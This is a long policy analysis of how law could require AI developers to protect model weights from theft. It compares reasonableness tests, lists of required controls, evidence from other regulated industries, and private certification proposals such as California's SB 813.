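*B* is the burden of the security measures, *P* is the probability of harm and *H* is the size of that harm. Subscript 1 refers to the company's existing security, and subscript 2 refers to its security with the extra control. The left side is the added burden, and the right side is the expected harm that the control removes. The Sedona Conference designed the test for personal information, so a court would apply it to model weights by analogy.

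Suppose a control costs $20 million a year and cuts the yearly risk of theft from 4 percent to 1 percent. If a theft would cost the developer $500 million and harm nobody else, the control saves an expected $15 million a year, and the developer may leave it out. If it would also cause $5 billion of harm to other people, the control saves an expected 3 percent of $5.5 billion, or $165 million, a year, and the developer must adopt it.

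A much more ambitious programme might cost $2 billion a year and cut the remaining risk from 1 percent to 0.2 percent. It would reduce the expected loss by only $44 million with the same $5.5 billion at stake, but by $8 billion if a theft would cause $1 trillion of harm.

| Measure | Yearly cost | Yearly theft risk | Harm from a theft | Expected harm removed | Does the test require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
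| Single control | $20 million | 4% to 1% | $500 million | $15 million | No |
| Single control | $20 million | 4% to 1% | $5.5 billion | $165 million | Yes |
| Large programme | $2 billion | 1% to 0.2% | $5.5 billion | $44 million | No |
| Large programme | $2 billion | 1% to 0.2% | $1 trillion | $8 billion | Yes |

(Strictly, the Sedona Conference subtracts the developer's own savings from the burden instead of adding them to the benefit. In the second row, that means comparing a net burden of $5 million with a benefit to others of $150 million. The answer is the same.)

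All these figures are invented, and in a real case experts would dispute each of them. The burden is probably the easiest to estimate. Anthropic, for instance, has been running workloads in its prototype environments to find out how much extreme security reduces productivity. Under the test, the burden includes both lost productivity and any new risks a control creates. If getting permission to use the weights takes too long, for example, researchers may start passing copies among themselves.

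The burden of a control also includes any loss of the product's benefits. A developer could argue that isolating its network would delay a model that helps find new medicines, and a court would have to put a value on that delay. The Sedona Conference's test doesn't excuse a company merely because it can't afford a control. If a company's product is risky and not very useful, the test could require security that would put the company out of business.

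The probability is harder to estimate. The Sedona Conference says security specialists have established methods for estimating likelihood, in answer to the cynical objection that people will choose whichever probability gives the result they want. Those methods have much less data to draw on when no one has confirmed a comparable theft. The court must also use what the developer knew or could reasonably have known at the time, so a theft doesn't by itself prove that it was likely.

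The size of the harm may be the most disputed figure. If a thief could download a public model that is nearly as good, stealing the weights adds little harm. Estimates in the hundreds of billions of dollars depend on rare disasters. The $2 billion programme becomes worthwhile when the expected harm from a theft passes $250 billion. At $13 million per death, which is close to the values American agencies have used, that is about 19,000 deaths. The programme would therefore be worthwhile to someone who thinks a theft has a 1 percent chance of leading to two million deaths, but not to someone who puts that chance at one in a million.

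The test also counts harm only if the law where it occurs provides a remedy. A patient's death after an attack on a hospital would often qualify. A foreign government's military advantage probably would not, although national security officials may worry about it most.

Hand came to doubt that anyone could put numbers into his formula. In a 1949 case that the Sedona Conference cites, he wrote of its "inherent uncertainties", but thought it could still help identify which factor decides a case. Here, the $20 million control is worthwhile once the harm to others passes about $167 million, so two experts whose estimates differ by a factor of ten could both recommend it. For the $2 billion programme, the answer depends almost entirely on how likely a catastrophe is, which the experts disagree about. A reasonableness standard therefore makes it fairly clear whether a developer needs cheap, effective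 controls such as hardware keys, but leaves it very uncertain whether the developer needs the measures that might stop a determined state.

### Must a private company stop a foreign intelligence service?

One view is that no company should have to defend against the strongest state agencies. Few companies could match their resources, and countries don't normally expect private businesses to defend themselves against foreign governments. A developer could cite the aerial photography case, since misconduct by a state is among the hardest to stop. Full protection may not be possible yet, and Anthropic says it cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers of any kind. If courts held developers liable for every successful theft by a state, they would in effect make developers insure the public against foreign espionage.

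The opposing view starts from the fact that reasonable care has never required guaranteed success. Like the barge's owner, a developer can take the precautions that are worth their cost, even if a state might still get through. Many of these precautions also work against criminals, and a state's hackers may well try a stolen password before anything more elaborate. A developer can also foresee that states would want to steal a model with military uses, and it chose to create that model. If it can't protect the model on an ordinary network, it could keep it off the network or delay training it.

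People who accept a duty to defend against attacks by states still disagree about how far it goes. *The Checklist*, a 2024 essay by an Anthropic researcher, argued that the first AI systems able to transform the economy would probably need protection against all but the most sophisticated of these attacks. A reader replied that this sounded like SL4, which wasn't enough for systems that states would so obviously want to steal.

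The second view fits negligence law better, because it treats attacks by states as one of the risks to weigh rather than a separate category the developer can ignore. But the first view is right about the most extreme measures. A court can't reasonably find a developer careless for lacking hardware that nobody sells. It could ask whether the developer should have trained the model at all, but few judges would want to decide that in a negligence case.

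SB 1047 would have settled part of this disagreement. If a law requires only "reasonable" security, a developer could argue that foreign intelligence services are the government's responsibility and that a court should not consider them when deciding what is reasonable. SB 1047 referred to advanced persistent threats, which would have ruled out that argument.

Whether a court counts attacks by states could decide a case. Suppose that a $50 million control does nothing against criminals but cuts the yearly risk of theft by a state from 3 percent to 2 percent. With $5.5 billion at stake, it saves an expected $55 million a year, slightly more than it costs. Only a court that counts attacks by states would require it. Even that court would find that the $2 billion programme fails the test if it put the harm at $5.5 billion. It could use that figure because SB 1047 required courts to count such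 attacks but did not specify how much harm to assume.

It would also have required developers to justify the limits of their own standards. If sued, a company whose standard excluded insiders recruited by a state, as Anthropic's did in May 2025, would have had to show that protecting against them wasn't worth the cost, not just that its standard didn't cover them.

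## Do lists of controls or general duties produce better security?

A court that weighs costs and benefits has to estimate how much a control lowers the risk of theft. A legislature choosing between a list of controls and a general duty has to make a similar estimate for a whole law. Nobody seems to have measured either effect for model weights, but other industries have used both kinds of law for decades, and a few researchers have tried to find out how well they worked.

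### RAND's comparison of American regimes

For their 2025 RAND report, Mitch and colleagues examined American security regimes in industries such as chemicals, electricity, nuclear power, health care and payment cards. They count seven regimes, although one of their tables lists eight. In early 2025, they also interviewed 17 people from the federal government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. Relatively few of them worked for an AI developer at the time.

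The interviewees disagreed about prescriptive requirements. One security manager found the detailed rules for contractors with classified information easier to follow because they were unambiguous. Others thought such rules were too rigid for real workplaces, and one expert warned that a company may complete the listed steps and assume it is secure. Outcome-based and risk-informed requirements avoid this rigidity but leave room for a company to do too little, so a regulator has to review each company's plan. These reviews take skilled staff and considerable judgement, and small companies may struggle to write a plan.

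Mitch and colleagues reached no firm conclusion about which form gives the best security, because there is little public data on how well security works at the regulated organisations. They rate a mandatory government regime "high" for security and an industry-led certification scheme "medium-low", but they base those ratings on the regulator's powers and the likely strictness of the standards, not on a measured difference in thefts.

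The case studies are more useful for showing how regimes go wrong. In several of them, the trouble lay in updating or checking the requirements, whichever form these took:

- **Chemical plants:** The objectives were broad, but some plants found the decade-old cybersecurity guidance no longer relevant to them.
- **Health data:** The number of investigators fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023 while breaches and complaints rose. At one point there were 60 investigators for more than a million organisations, or about one for every 17,000.
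- **Payment cards:** The industry's standard is detailed and relies partly on automatic scans. Some scanners failed to consistently detect known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates.
- **Defence contractors:** The Department of Defense at first let contractors vouch for their own compliance with its cybersecurity requirements. When auditors checked a sample in 2019, they found contractors without multi-factor login.

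The electricity industry's standards were originally voluntary, and some companies did not fully follow them until Congress made them enforceable in 2005. A later government review found that the grid's cybersecurity standards still did not fully cover recognised best practices.

### A pipeline rule rewritten after a year

The rules for American fuel pipelines come closest to a direct comparison, because the same regulator tried both approaches on the same companies. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipeline security, issued a detailed cybersecurity directive in July 2021, two months after criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline with ransomware.

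According to Duo's *TSA Updates Security Requirements For Pipeline Operators*, operators complained that the directive imposed practices designed for office computers on the equipment that runs pipelines. Multi-factor login was a particular problem because a small controller attached to a valve may have no way to prompt for the code that an office worker would type in from a phone. SecurityWeek, citing Politico, reports that requests for workarounds and extra time overwhelmed TSA's cybersecurity team.

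In July 2022, TSA replaced the directive with one that focuses on "performance-based – rather than prescriptive – measures" (TSA, 2022). The new directive specifies results, such as separating the pipeline's control systems from other networks, and lets operators choose the methods. Data Protection Report's *TSA transitions to results based approach in revised pipeline cybersecurity directive* (2022) attributes the change to operators' feedback that many of the earlier requirements were unworkable for their systems.

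However, it still required each operator to submit an implementation plan by 25 October 2022 and follow it once TSA had approved it, according to Dragos' *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02C*, a summary by an industrial security company. An approved plan works much like a list of required controls for one company. It also resembles the frameworks that American states require of AI developers, except that a regulator decides whether the plan is good enough.

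TSA probably wrote a better second directive because it had tried the first. According to Pipeline & Gas Journal (2022), the agency used what it learned from evaluating operators' submissions under the old requirements. Schuett and colleagues suggested that AI regulators start with principles and move to rules as they gain expertise, but TSA gained some of its expertise from rules that fitted badly.

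TSA learned whether operators could comply, which makes the episode good evidence that a hastily written list can be unworkable. It provides almost no evidence that the replacement made pipelines safer, because TSA does not appear to have published a comparison of break-ins before and after the change.

The term "performance-based" can also make cybersecurity rules sound more measurable than they are. A regulator can measure a factory's emissions every day, but usually nobody knows whether a network is well separated until someone attacks it or simulates an attack. Columbia University (2024) told the White House's cybersecurity office in a submission that cyber regulators use "performance-based" in nearly the opposite sense to regulators of physical assets.

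### "Required" and "addressable" in health care

The federal Security Rule for health data, made under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), mixes the two approaches. Hospitals and insurers must implement its "required" measures as written. For an "addressable" measure, they first assess whether it is reasonable and appropriate for them. If it isn't, they must record why and adopt an equivalent alternative, as Live Compliance's *The 2026 HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul* explains. Encryption is addressable, and MD Anderson, a hospital that chose to encrypt, still successfully disputed what the rule required.

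Live Compliance, a compliance vendor, says many organisations have misread "addressable" as "optional" and used that reading to justify skipping encryption or multi-factor login. The word is easy to misread this way, but the company would probably gain customers from a stricter rule, so its account is weak evidence of how common the mistake is.

In January 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed to remove the distinction and make the rule much more specific. Bright Defense's *HIPAA Rule Rewrite Puts Cyber Controls On The Clock* (2026) lists measures the proposal would require, including encryption, multi-factor login, network maps, simulated attacks and annual audits. HHS was responding to a large rise between 2018 and 2023 in breaches affecting at least 500 people, according to Bourque's *HIPAA Security Rule Amendments Now Projected for July 2027* (2026).

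That rise doesn't show that the flexible wording failed, because ransomware also spread in those years and HHS had fewer investigators than in 2010. A stricter rule with the same number of investigators might change less than intended.

HHS received nearly 5,000 comments on the proposal. It has moved the expected date of a final rule from May 2026 to July 2027, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027*, a law firm's analysis, suggests that the department may be considering narrowing the proposal. The old rule, with its two kinds of measure, applies until a final rule takes effect.

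### Encryption and lost hospital data

*Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* (Miller and Tucker, 2011) found that hospitals with encryption software were more likely to suffer a publicised loss of data. It was one of the first statistical studies of a security control in hospitals.

Miller and Tucker followed 4,325 American hospitals from 2005 to 2008, combining an annual survey of hospitals' software with a list of breaches that volunteers compiled from news reports and public records. An average of 1.9 percent of the hospitals had a publicised breach each year. In a simple comparison, encryption was associated with a 1.2 percentage point higher risk of a publicised breach. After they accounted for differences in the hospitals' size, finances and computer systems, the increase was 0.4 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.65.

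Two-thirds of the apparent effect therefore came from measurable differences between the hospitals, and unmeasured differences might explain some of the rest. A hospital with especially tempting data might use more encryption and also lose more data. Miller and Tucker tried to account for this by using state breach laws. Some states excused organisations from notifying patients if the lost data was encrypted, which gave hospitals a reason unrelated to their own risk to buy encryption software. The association between encryption and data loss was still positive.

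The increase was in lost equipment and fraud. Miller and Tucker speculate that staff take less care of a laptop when they think its contents are safe, and that managers pay less attention to who can read the data internally. They give the example of a nurse whose laptop, containing information on 28,400 patients, was stolen from a car. The data was encrypted, but the nurse had kept the username and password with the computer.

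The study has serious weaknesses as evidence about theft by hackers. The survey asked only whether a hospital used encryption, not how much. A lost laptop could count as a breach even if nobody could read its data. Only eight of the breaches involved hackers, too few to analyse. The study still gives some reason to doubt laws that reward a company merely for having encryption software, but it does not show that encryption makes data easier to steal.

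### Which controls go with fewer incidents

A newer review, Woods and Seymour's *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), covers 18 studies that linked organisations' security measures to real incidents or their costs. Eleven came from insurers and security companies and seven from academics. Reducing the number of ways into an organisation's systems had the strongest link with fewer incidents, followed by fixing known software flaws quickly.

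One insurance study in the review, by the broker Marsh, compared firms that had particular controls with firms that did not. A higher number in the table means a larger reduction in the likelihood of a claim.

| Control | Reduction factor |
|---|---|
| Hardening, such as switching off features that nobody needs | 5.58 |
| Managing accounts with special privileges | 2.92 |
| Monitoring individual machines | 2.23 |
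| Security training | 1.76 |
| Email filtering | 1.56 |
| Multi-factor login | 1.44 |

Multi-factor login had the weakest effect of the 11 controls that Marsh tested. But a Microsoft study in the same review found that multi-factor login cut the risk of an intruder taking over an individual account by 99 percent. Both results could be right, because if a company protects 950 of its 1,000 accounts, an intruder can still try the other 50. Marsh's clients may also face more capable attackers, and its study did not adjust for other differences between the firms.

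Woods and Seymour conclude that how an organisation implements a control matters more than whether it has one, and that laws requiring specific controls are therefore "unlikely to result in risk reduction". They would prefer governments to help organisations run their security well, for example by publishing lists of the software flaws that attackers exploit. A law that required firms to fix every flaw by a set deadline would waste effort, because attackers never use about 95 percent of flaws.

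Their conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the review compares organisations that have a control with those that lack it, not companies under different laws. One of its own results also favours lists. In a survey of Israeli firms, 42 percent of those that had adopted six basic controls, including a strong password policy, up-to-date software, two-factor login and encryption, reported an attack in the past year, compared with 80 percent of the others. The firms reported their own controls and attacks, so the true gap may be smaller, but a lawmaker could reasonably take the result as an argument for requiring a short list of basic controls.

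Almost all the studies in the review show only correlations, and companies published many of them without academic review. Researchers have also mostly studied what they can see from outside a network, so controls on staff inside it get less attention than they may deserve.

### Regulated and unregulated industries

There is less evidence about laws themselves. *The Efficacy of Cybersecurity Regulation* (Thaw, 2014) compared 810 breaches in American finance and health care with 1,297 in other industries, all reported between 2000 and 2010. Federal rules already required the finance and health care firms to write and follow their own security plans. Both groups later came under state laws requiring them to disclose breaches. Thaw treated those state laws as directive regulation because many of them exempted encrypted data, which in effect required firms to encrypt it, so his example of a list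 of controls has only one item.

Thaw assumes that by about summer 2008 firms knew they had to report. From then on, the number of reports per month fell by 0.59 each month in the previously unregulated industries and by 0.15 in the regulated ones. Thaw argues that if both groups had equal incentives and were approaching the same limit, reports fell more slowly in the regulated industries because those industries had less room for improvement. He infers that combining the two kinds of regulation may be up to four times as effective as directive regulation alone.

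The inference is fragile because a slow decline would also be expected if the federal rules did little, or if criminals were turning to banks and hospitals. The regulated industries' decline was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.12), so they may not have improved at all. The factor of four also depends on comparing absolute numbers. If Thaw's months run from January 2000, his fitted lines fall from about 27 reports a month to 10 in the unregulated industries, and from about 14 to 10 in the regulated ones. In percentage terms, the unregulated industries' decline was only a little over twice as large as the regulated industries'.

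The Internet Security Alliance's *Is Regulation the Answer to Our Cybersecurity Problem?* cites contrary evidence from a survey in which finance and health care regularly ranked below largely unregulated sectors. The alliance is an industry group with an interest in that finding, and the lower rankings may simply reflect more frequent criminal attacks on banks and hospitals.

*What Work?*, a study of natural experiments in cybersecurity policy, has the most encouraging result for regulation. It estimates that New York's rules for financial firms led to about 27 fewer breaches in the following year, and finds no effect in three other cases. New York's rules name specific controls, so this is some evidence in favour of a list. But the study mentions differences in scope and penalties that could explain the result, and warns that the effect may not hold in other settings.

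### The usual arguments

Whether security rules stay current seems to depend more on the regulator's willingness to revise them than on their form. Critics of lists say that they go out of date, but the 2021 pipeline directive caused trouble mainly because it was unsuitable from the start, and TSA replaced it within about a year. The flexible chemical programme kept outdated guidance for much longer, and the partly flexible health rule has gone more than ten years without a major update. Some controls also age slowly. Organisations have been patching software and closing off unneeded access for decades, and Woods and Seymour still rank these first. A requirement to use a particular cipher or kind of login code would date faster.

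The complaint that lists encourage box-ticking has better support. The faulty payment-card scans, the hospitals' encryption software and Marsh's figures for multi-factor login all suggest that an organisation can have a control and get little from it. Thaw also interviewed security chiefs at large multinational companies and found that the state disclosure laws made companies rely less on their technical staff, while the federal planning rules made companies rely on them more. However, no federal rule forced the hospitals to adopt encryption, so organisations can implement a control badly even without a legal list. A list can also reduce the problem by requiring that a control cover every account and that someone test the result.

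The confusion over "addressable" suggests that general duties can tell companies too little about what to do. Mitch and colleagues report that small health providers struggled to write the risk assessments required of them, and Thaw concluded from his interviews that unclear "reasonableness" requirements hindered compliance. But one security chief found that the FTC's case against the retailer TJX showed him what not to do and helped him defend good practices inside his company. Lists can also fail to give clear notice. TSA restricted the circulation of its 2021 directive for security reasons, so operators could not freely show it to their contractors and vendors, according to Dragos.

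Regulators can enforce a general duty before any harm occurs, so the argument that such duties act only afterwards confuses a duty's wording with its enforcement. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024), a paper on breach-disclosure laws, distinguishes rules that require firms to act before an incident from rules that impose consequences afterwards. A general duty can belong to either group. TSA approves pipeline operators' plans without waiting for an attack, even though the directive mostly specifies results. HHS could also have audited hospitals from the beginning, but in the early years it rarely did so without a complaint or a breach. When it did audit a sample, it found widespread non-compliance. Compliance was similarly poor among the defence contractors, who had specific requirements but nobody checking them.

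### How far this carries over to weights

Most of this evidence concerns personal data, which many organisations hold and which ordinary criminals steal in bulk or staff lose by accident. Someone who wants a frontier model must get into one of a few companies and has good reason to persist. The controls may therefore work less well for weights than for personal data. In a study of Google accounts that Woods and Seymour cite, login prompts on a user's device stopped 94 percent of attacks that began with phishing but only 76 percent of targeted attacks. Fixing the flaws that criminals are known to exploit also gives less protection against an intelligence service, which may know of a flaw that nobody else has found.

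Failure also means different things for health data and model weights. A hospital that loses an encrypted laptop may have to report a breach, while a developer that loses an encrypted copy of its weights has lost very little if the key is safe. But a law that halved health breaches would be a clear success, whereas a developer that blocks nine attempts to copy its weights and misses the tenth has still permanently lost control of the model.

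The findings about people and upkeep probably apply best to AI developers. A researcher can leave a password beside a laptop as easily as a nurse can, and encryption does not stop an insider who is allowed to read the file. Having fewer ways into a system should also help, since that advantage depends little on what the system stores. AI regulators could run short of inspectors too, although they would have far fewer companies to visit than HHS has.

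Having so few companies makes it very hard to test a weights law by counting thefts. Suppose that there are five frontier developers, each with an independent 4 percent chance of losing its weights in any year, and that a new law cuts this to 1 percent. The chance of seeing no thefts in five years would be

0.96^25 ≈ 36 percent without the law, and 0.99^25 ≈ 78 percent with it.

Five years without a reported theft would therefore be only about twice as likely under a law that prevented three-quarters of thefts as under one that prevented none, even if every theft were detected and disclosed.

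The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* argues that governments lack the measurements to tell whether cybersecurity in general is getting better or worse. For model weights, they could get more data by simulating attacks. If a regulator had the same team try to copy a dummy file from each of five developers every six months, it would have 50 results after five years, instead of evidence from perhaps one real theft. The results would depend on how closely the team imitated a real attacker, and developers might prepare for the test. But the regulator could run the same test before and after a change in the law, which the TSA does not seem to have done for pipelines.

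## Can a law combine a general duty with a list of controls?

A law on weight security can combine a general duty with a list of required controls. Several of the laws described so far mix a general duty with specific requirements, but they connect the two in different ways. The connection can decide whether a developer is liable when it has every control on the list and a thief still takes the weights.

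### Four combinations

The clauses below are invented. They all refer to the same list of two controls: a hardware key for every account that can read the weights, and a limit on how fast data can leave the system that stores them.

- A minimum list plus a general duty: "A developer shall have the listed controls and shall take any other measures that are reasonable." Massachusetts and the FTC's Safeguards Rule follow roughly this pattern.
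- A general duty with a safe harbour: "A developer shall take reasonable measures. A developer that has the listed controls satisfies this duty." Ohio's defence for businesses that follow a recognised standard is similar.
- A list with equivalents: "A developer shall have each listed control or another measure that protects at least as well." The EU's Code of Practice lets signatories depart from its measures on much the same terms.
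- A general duty that an agency fills in: "A developer shall take reasonable measures, which the agency shall specify by regulation." Congress used this approach when it told the FTC to set security standards for financial firms.

### The invented theft under six designs

In the invented theft, the contractor's account did not require a hardware key, the network had no limit on outgoing data, and 400 staff members could also read the weights. The developer noticed the copying after nine days. Suppose the Attorney General enforces each law and can sue over a violation before any theft occurs.

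Under a bare reasonableness duty, the Attorney General has to prove that leaving out the key or the limit was unreasonable, using evidence about what each control costs, how much risk it removes and what other developers do. The developer can reply that its rivals also let contractors log in with passwords. The Attorney General could have sued before the theft, but would have had to prove the same thing without the theft as evidence.

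If a law requires a developer to write and follow its own security framework, the Attorney General has to show that the developer broke a promise in that framework or made a false statement. A developer that promised only long passwords and a monthly log review keeps its promises by doing those two things.

A minimum list makes the case much shorter. The Attorney General can use a login record and a test transfer to show that the contractor could sign in without a key and that the store had no limit. An inspector could have found both failures on any day before the theft. The Attorney General could also argue under the general duty that nine days was too slow, but would need experts again to do so.

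A safe harbour gives the Attorney General only limited help. The developer has neither listed control, so it can't use the safe harbour. But lacking a listed control is not in itself a violation, so the Attorney General still has to prove that the developer's security was unreasonable. The list may serve as evidence that the controls are practical.

If the law allows equivalents, the parties will argue over whether the developer's substitute for the key is good enough. Suppose the contractor could log in only from a laptop the developer managed. One expert might say this protects as well as a hardware key, because a stolen password is useless on any other machine. Another might reply that malware on the laptop would let the intruder in, much as a virus did in the Choice Escrow theft. The law should therefore specify who has to prove equivalence. New York's financial rules avoid part of this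 dispute by requiring written approval of a substitute, and under such a rule a developer without that document would lose quickly. This developer would lose anyway, because it had no substitute for the outgoing limit.

When a law leaves an agency to specify what the duty requires, the outcome of a case depends on when the theft happened. After the regulation takes effect, the case resembles one under a minimum list, assuming the agency chose these controls. Before then, the Attorney General can at best enforce the general duty, and a court might hold that there is nothing to enforce until the agency acts. The wait can be long, since the health department expects to take 30 months to finalize its proposed security rule. A statute can at least say that the general duty applies in the meantime.

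| Design | What the enforcer must prove | The developer's best answer | Could the enforcer have acted before the theft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare reasonableness duty | Leaving out the key or the limit was unreasonable | Rivals do the same, or the controls cost too much | Yes, but only by winning the full argument about reasonableness |
| Self-written framework duty | The developer broke its framework or made a false statement | It never promised a key or a limit | No, because it kept its promises |
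| Minimum list plus general duty | The key and the limit were missing | Almost none | Yes, after a simple inspection |
| General duty with safe harbour | Leaving out the key or the limit was unreasonable | The list is optional, and its own security was reasonable | Yes, with the same difficulty as under the bare duty |
| List with equivalents | The key or the limit was missing, and perhaps that no substitute was as good | A managed laptop replaced the key | Yes, after an inspection and a review of any substitute |
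| General duty filled in by an agency | A breach of the regulation, or unreasonableness if there is no regulation yet | The regulation was not in force | Easily after the regulation takes effect, with difficulty before |

The last column applies only if somebody knew about the contractor's account. Without an inspector, an auditor or a worried employee, nobody would have noticed the account under any of the six designs.

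### A thief who gets past the list

If the developer had both listed controls, who wins depends on how the law combines the general duty with the list. Suppose a bribed engineer signs in with a valid hardware key and copies the weights over several months, staying below the limit.

Under the minimum list plus a general duty, the Attorney General can still argue that a developer with both listed controls acted unreasonably by letting 400 people read the weights when 20 would have been enough. Under the safe harbour, the same two controls satisfy the developer's duty, and the case ends. It also ends under a list with equivalents, because no other duty applies.

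Legislators who trust their list might accept a safe harbour, since developers would know exactly when they had done enough. A safe harbour based on a list of two items would be a mistake. The question is closer for a list like the appendix to the EU's Code, though even that list could miss a method of theft nobody had thought of. A legislature could also turn the safe harbour into a presumption. The developer would then win unless the Attorney General showed, for example, that the developer had known about a serious weakness outside the list and ignored it. Utah's data-breach defence has an exception of this kind.

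A minimum list with a general duty above it has the opposite drawback. Opponents' complaint that SB 1047 was vague would apply to everything above the minimum, including the costly defences against foreign states on which experts disagree most.

### Who could keep the list current

A legislature that writes a control into a statute has to pass another statute to change it. That may be tolerable for hardware keys and a short register of copies of the weights, but it would work badly for protected hardware that nobody sells yet.

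An agency can revise a list without a new statute, but Khan points out that binding rules require public notice and comment and a reasoned basis for each change. A proposal for an "adaptive" regulator that leaves out this process is therefore incomplete. Khan also defends the delay this causes, because open consultation lets regulated companies plan ahead and makes it harder for them to capture the revision. TSA replaced its pipeline directive in a year partly because Congress allows it to issue urgent security directives without notice and comment. An AI regulator would need a similar power from Congress to move as fast.

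A standards body can often act faster than a legislature and draw on more specialists, but American constitutional law limits how far a legislature can delegate lawmaking to a private group. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners' representatives set hours and wages for competitors who had not agreed. In 1940, it upheld a later coal law under which industry boards proposed minimum prices and a government commission could approve or change them.

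In 2022 the Fifth Circuit struck down a law under which a private horse-racing authority wrote safety rules and the FTC could check only whether they were consistent with the statute. Congress amended the law within weeks to let the FTC change the rules, and the Sixth Circuit upheld the amended version in 2023. A weights law that required developers to follow whatever the SL5 Task Force published would be open to the same constitutional challenge, especially since engineers from frontier developers helped to write its standard. The law would be much less vulnerable if an agency could reject or amend each control. State constitutions also limit delegation to private bodies, and some state courts are stricter than federal ones.

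When a federal agency incorporates an outside document into a regulation, it can adopt only a particular edition, and later revisions have no legal effect until the agency amends the regulation. Many state courts also refuse to let a legislature adopt future editions of a private code in advance. A law that adopted the 2016 edition of the CIS Controls, for example, would still require its old list of 20 controls.

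Drafters can reduce the problem by having an agency adopt each new edition through a short rulemaking. They can also use the outside standard only in a safe harbour, as Ohio does. A court has less reason to object to a safe harbour, because no business has to follow the private body's list.

Private verifiers licensed by the government could update their tests without rulemaking. Each verifier might then have a different list of controls, and a developer could choose the verifier whose list is easiest to meet.

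### Whether a public list helps thieves

Attackers can learn from a published list which controls to expect, though how much this matters depends on the list's level of detail. Knowing that every account needs a hardware key helps an attacker almost not at all, since a good control still works against someone who knows about it. Designers of encryption systems have long assumed that the attacker knows everything except the key.

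Exact thresholds are different because a thief who knows them can stay below them. Suppose a regulation required an alarm whenever more than 100 gigabytes left the store in a day. A thief who took 99 gigabytes a day would have a two-terabyte file in about three weeks without setting off the alarm. The regulation could instead require an alarm with a tested threshold and have each developer file the number confidentially.

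Keeping the whole list secret would do more harm than good. Developers and their contractors would still need copies to have fair notice of the requirements, as pipeline operators found when TSA restricted access to its directive. Researchers and rival experts could no longer point out that a control was out of date.

### Starting with principles

*From Principles to Rules*, by Schuett and colleagues, proposes starting mostly with principles, under close supervision, and adding rules later. This position allows for more change over time than the others in this debate.

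A critic could object that the first stage is the dangerous one. No American regulator currently supervises how developers protect weights, so each developer would interpret a principle enacted today for itself until a court ruled otherwise. That delay is riskier for weight security than for safety reports, because a company can't recover stolen weights the way it can correct a badly worded report.

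Schuett and colleagues could fairly reply that their recommendation depends on close oversight and lets the form vary between requirements. A general duty plus a minimum list of controls fits that recommendation quite well if the list starts with familiar controls, such as hardware keys, and the regulator adds to it as it learns.

### Standards set by the government

In September 2026 a coalition of 20 organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to the leaders of the Senate. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the coalition asked that the government, not AI companies, set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable" safety standards. It also asked for compulsory independent audits and a federal minimum that lets states go further. It argued that the public can't tell whether companies follow best practices or even their own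 commitments on security. The coalition did not choose between lists and general duties, but a law that only required companies to follow a framework they wrote themselves would plainly not meet what the coalition asked for.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also supported binding rules. In June he argued for a regime modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block models that fail to meet high standards, according to *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

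The main objection is that a government agency may lack the money and skill to write good standards. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote the weight controls in the diffusion rule, and policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that it has too little funding and outdated computer systems, despite bipartisan support. He also worries that a central AI regulator would attract lobbying from professions that want to slow AI down for their own economic reasons.

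Lobbying is much less of a concern for a regulator with authority only over weight security, since lawyers and teachers gain little from a rule about login keys. Funding is a more serious problem. But Khan observes that with roughly five frontier developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a new private assessment industry.

### Private oversight in exchange for protection

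Ball proposes that a government commission license several competing private bodies. Each body would publish technical standards for safety and security, certify developers that chose to join, and audit them once a year. In return, a certified developer would not be liable in tort for other people's misuse of its models unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

Ball argues that judges and juries would otherwise set the first standards for AI, without special expertise and in whatever order cases arrived. He compares AI to electricity and the telephone network, whose providers generally aren't liable for their customers' crimes. He also argues that competition between private bodies would let them experiment with new ways of checking developers, including the use of AI.

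It is unclear whether the protection would cover stolen weights. Ball writes in one place that it covers "misuse by others", which would include misuse by a thief, and elsewhere that it covers misuse by users or customers, which arguably would not. He would still hold developers liable for a model that escapes from their own systems. A theft made possible by poor security seems closer to that case than to a customer's fraud, so a statute should specify whether the protection covers theft.

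A developer that has to compensate outsiders would buy the $5 million measure in the earlier example, but if the protection did cover theft, a certified developer would buy it only if the private body required it or if omitting it would count as gross negligence. The public would therefore depend heavily on the private body's standards, and developers could all choose the most lenient body.

Ball answers this objection with a severe penalty. If a private body negligently overlooked a developer's failures, the commission could revoke its licence, and every developer it had certified would lose protection. Each developer would then have a reason to avoid a lax body. The arrangement is clever, but it would be weaker in a small industry, where a commission might hesitate to revoke a licence if that exposed half of the country's frontier developers to lawsuits at once. Revocation would also come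 after the weights had been stolen. Ball also offers weaker versions, such as limiting the protection to incidents that cause less than $500 million of damage, or replacing it with a presumption of reasonable care that victims could rebut. The presumption seems better suited to weights, because it leaves victims some chance of proving that the certified security was poor.

Ball made the proposal while working at research and policy organisations. One of these, Fathom, sponsored the California bill that came closest to enacting it. Ball has since joined OpenAI, according to Carnegie's *Trust but Verify*.

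### SB 813 and AB 1405

That bill, SB 813, originally offered developers strong legal protection in return for certification. Pillsbury described the 2025 version as a "certification shield" that gave developers an affirmative defence. A version reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) contained a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care.

By June 2026 the bill instead called for a seven-member state commission to publish minimum and advanced standards and review them at least once a year. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about every use of AI, and that the bill did not say whether the commission had to follow the usual procedure for making rules. The legislature dropped the commission before passing the bill.

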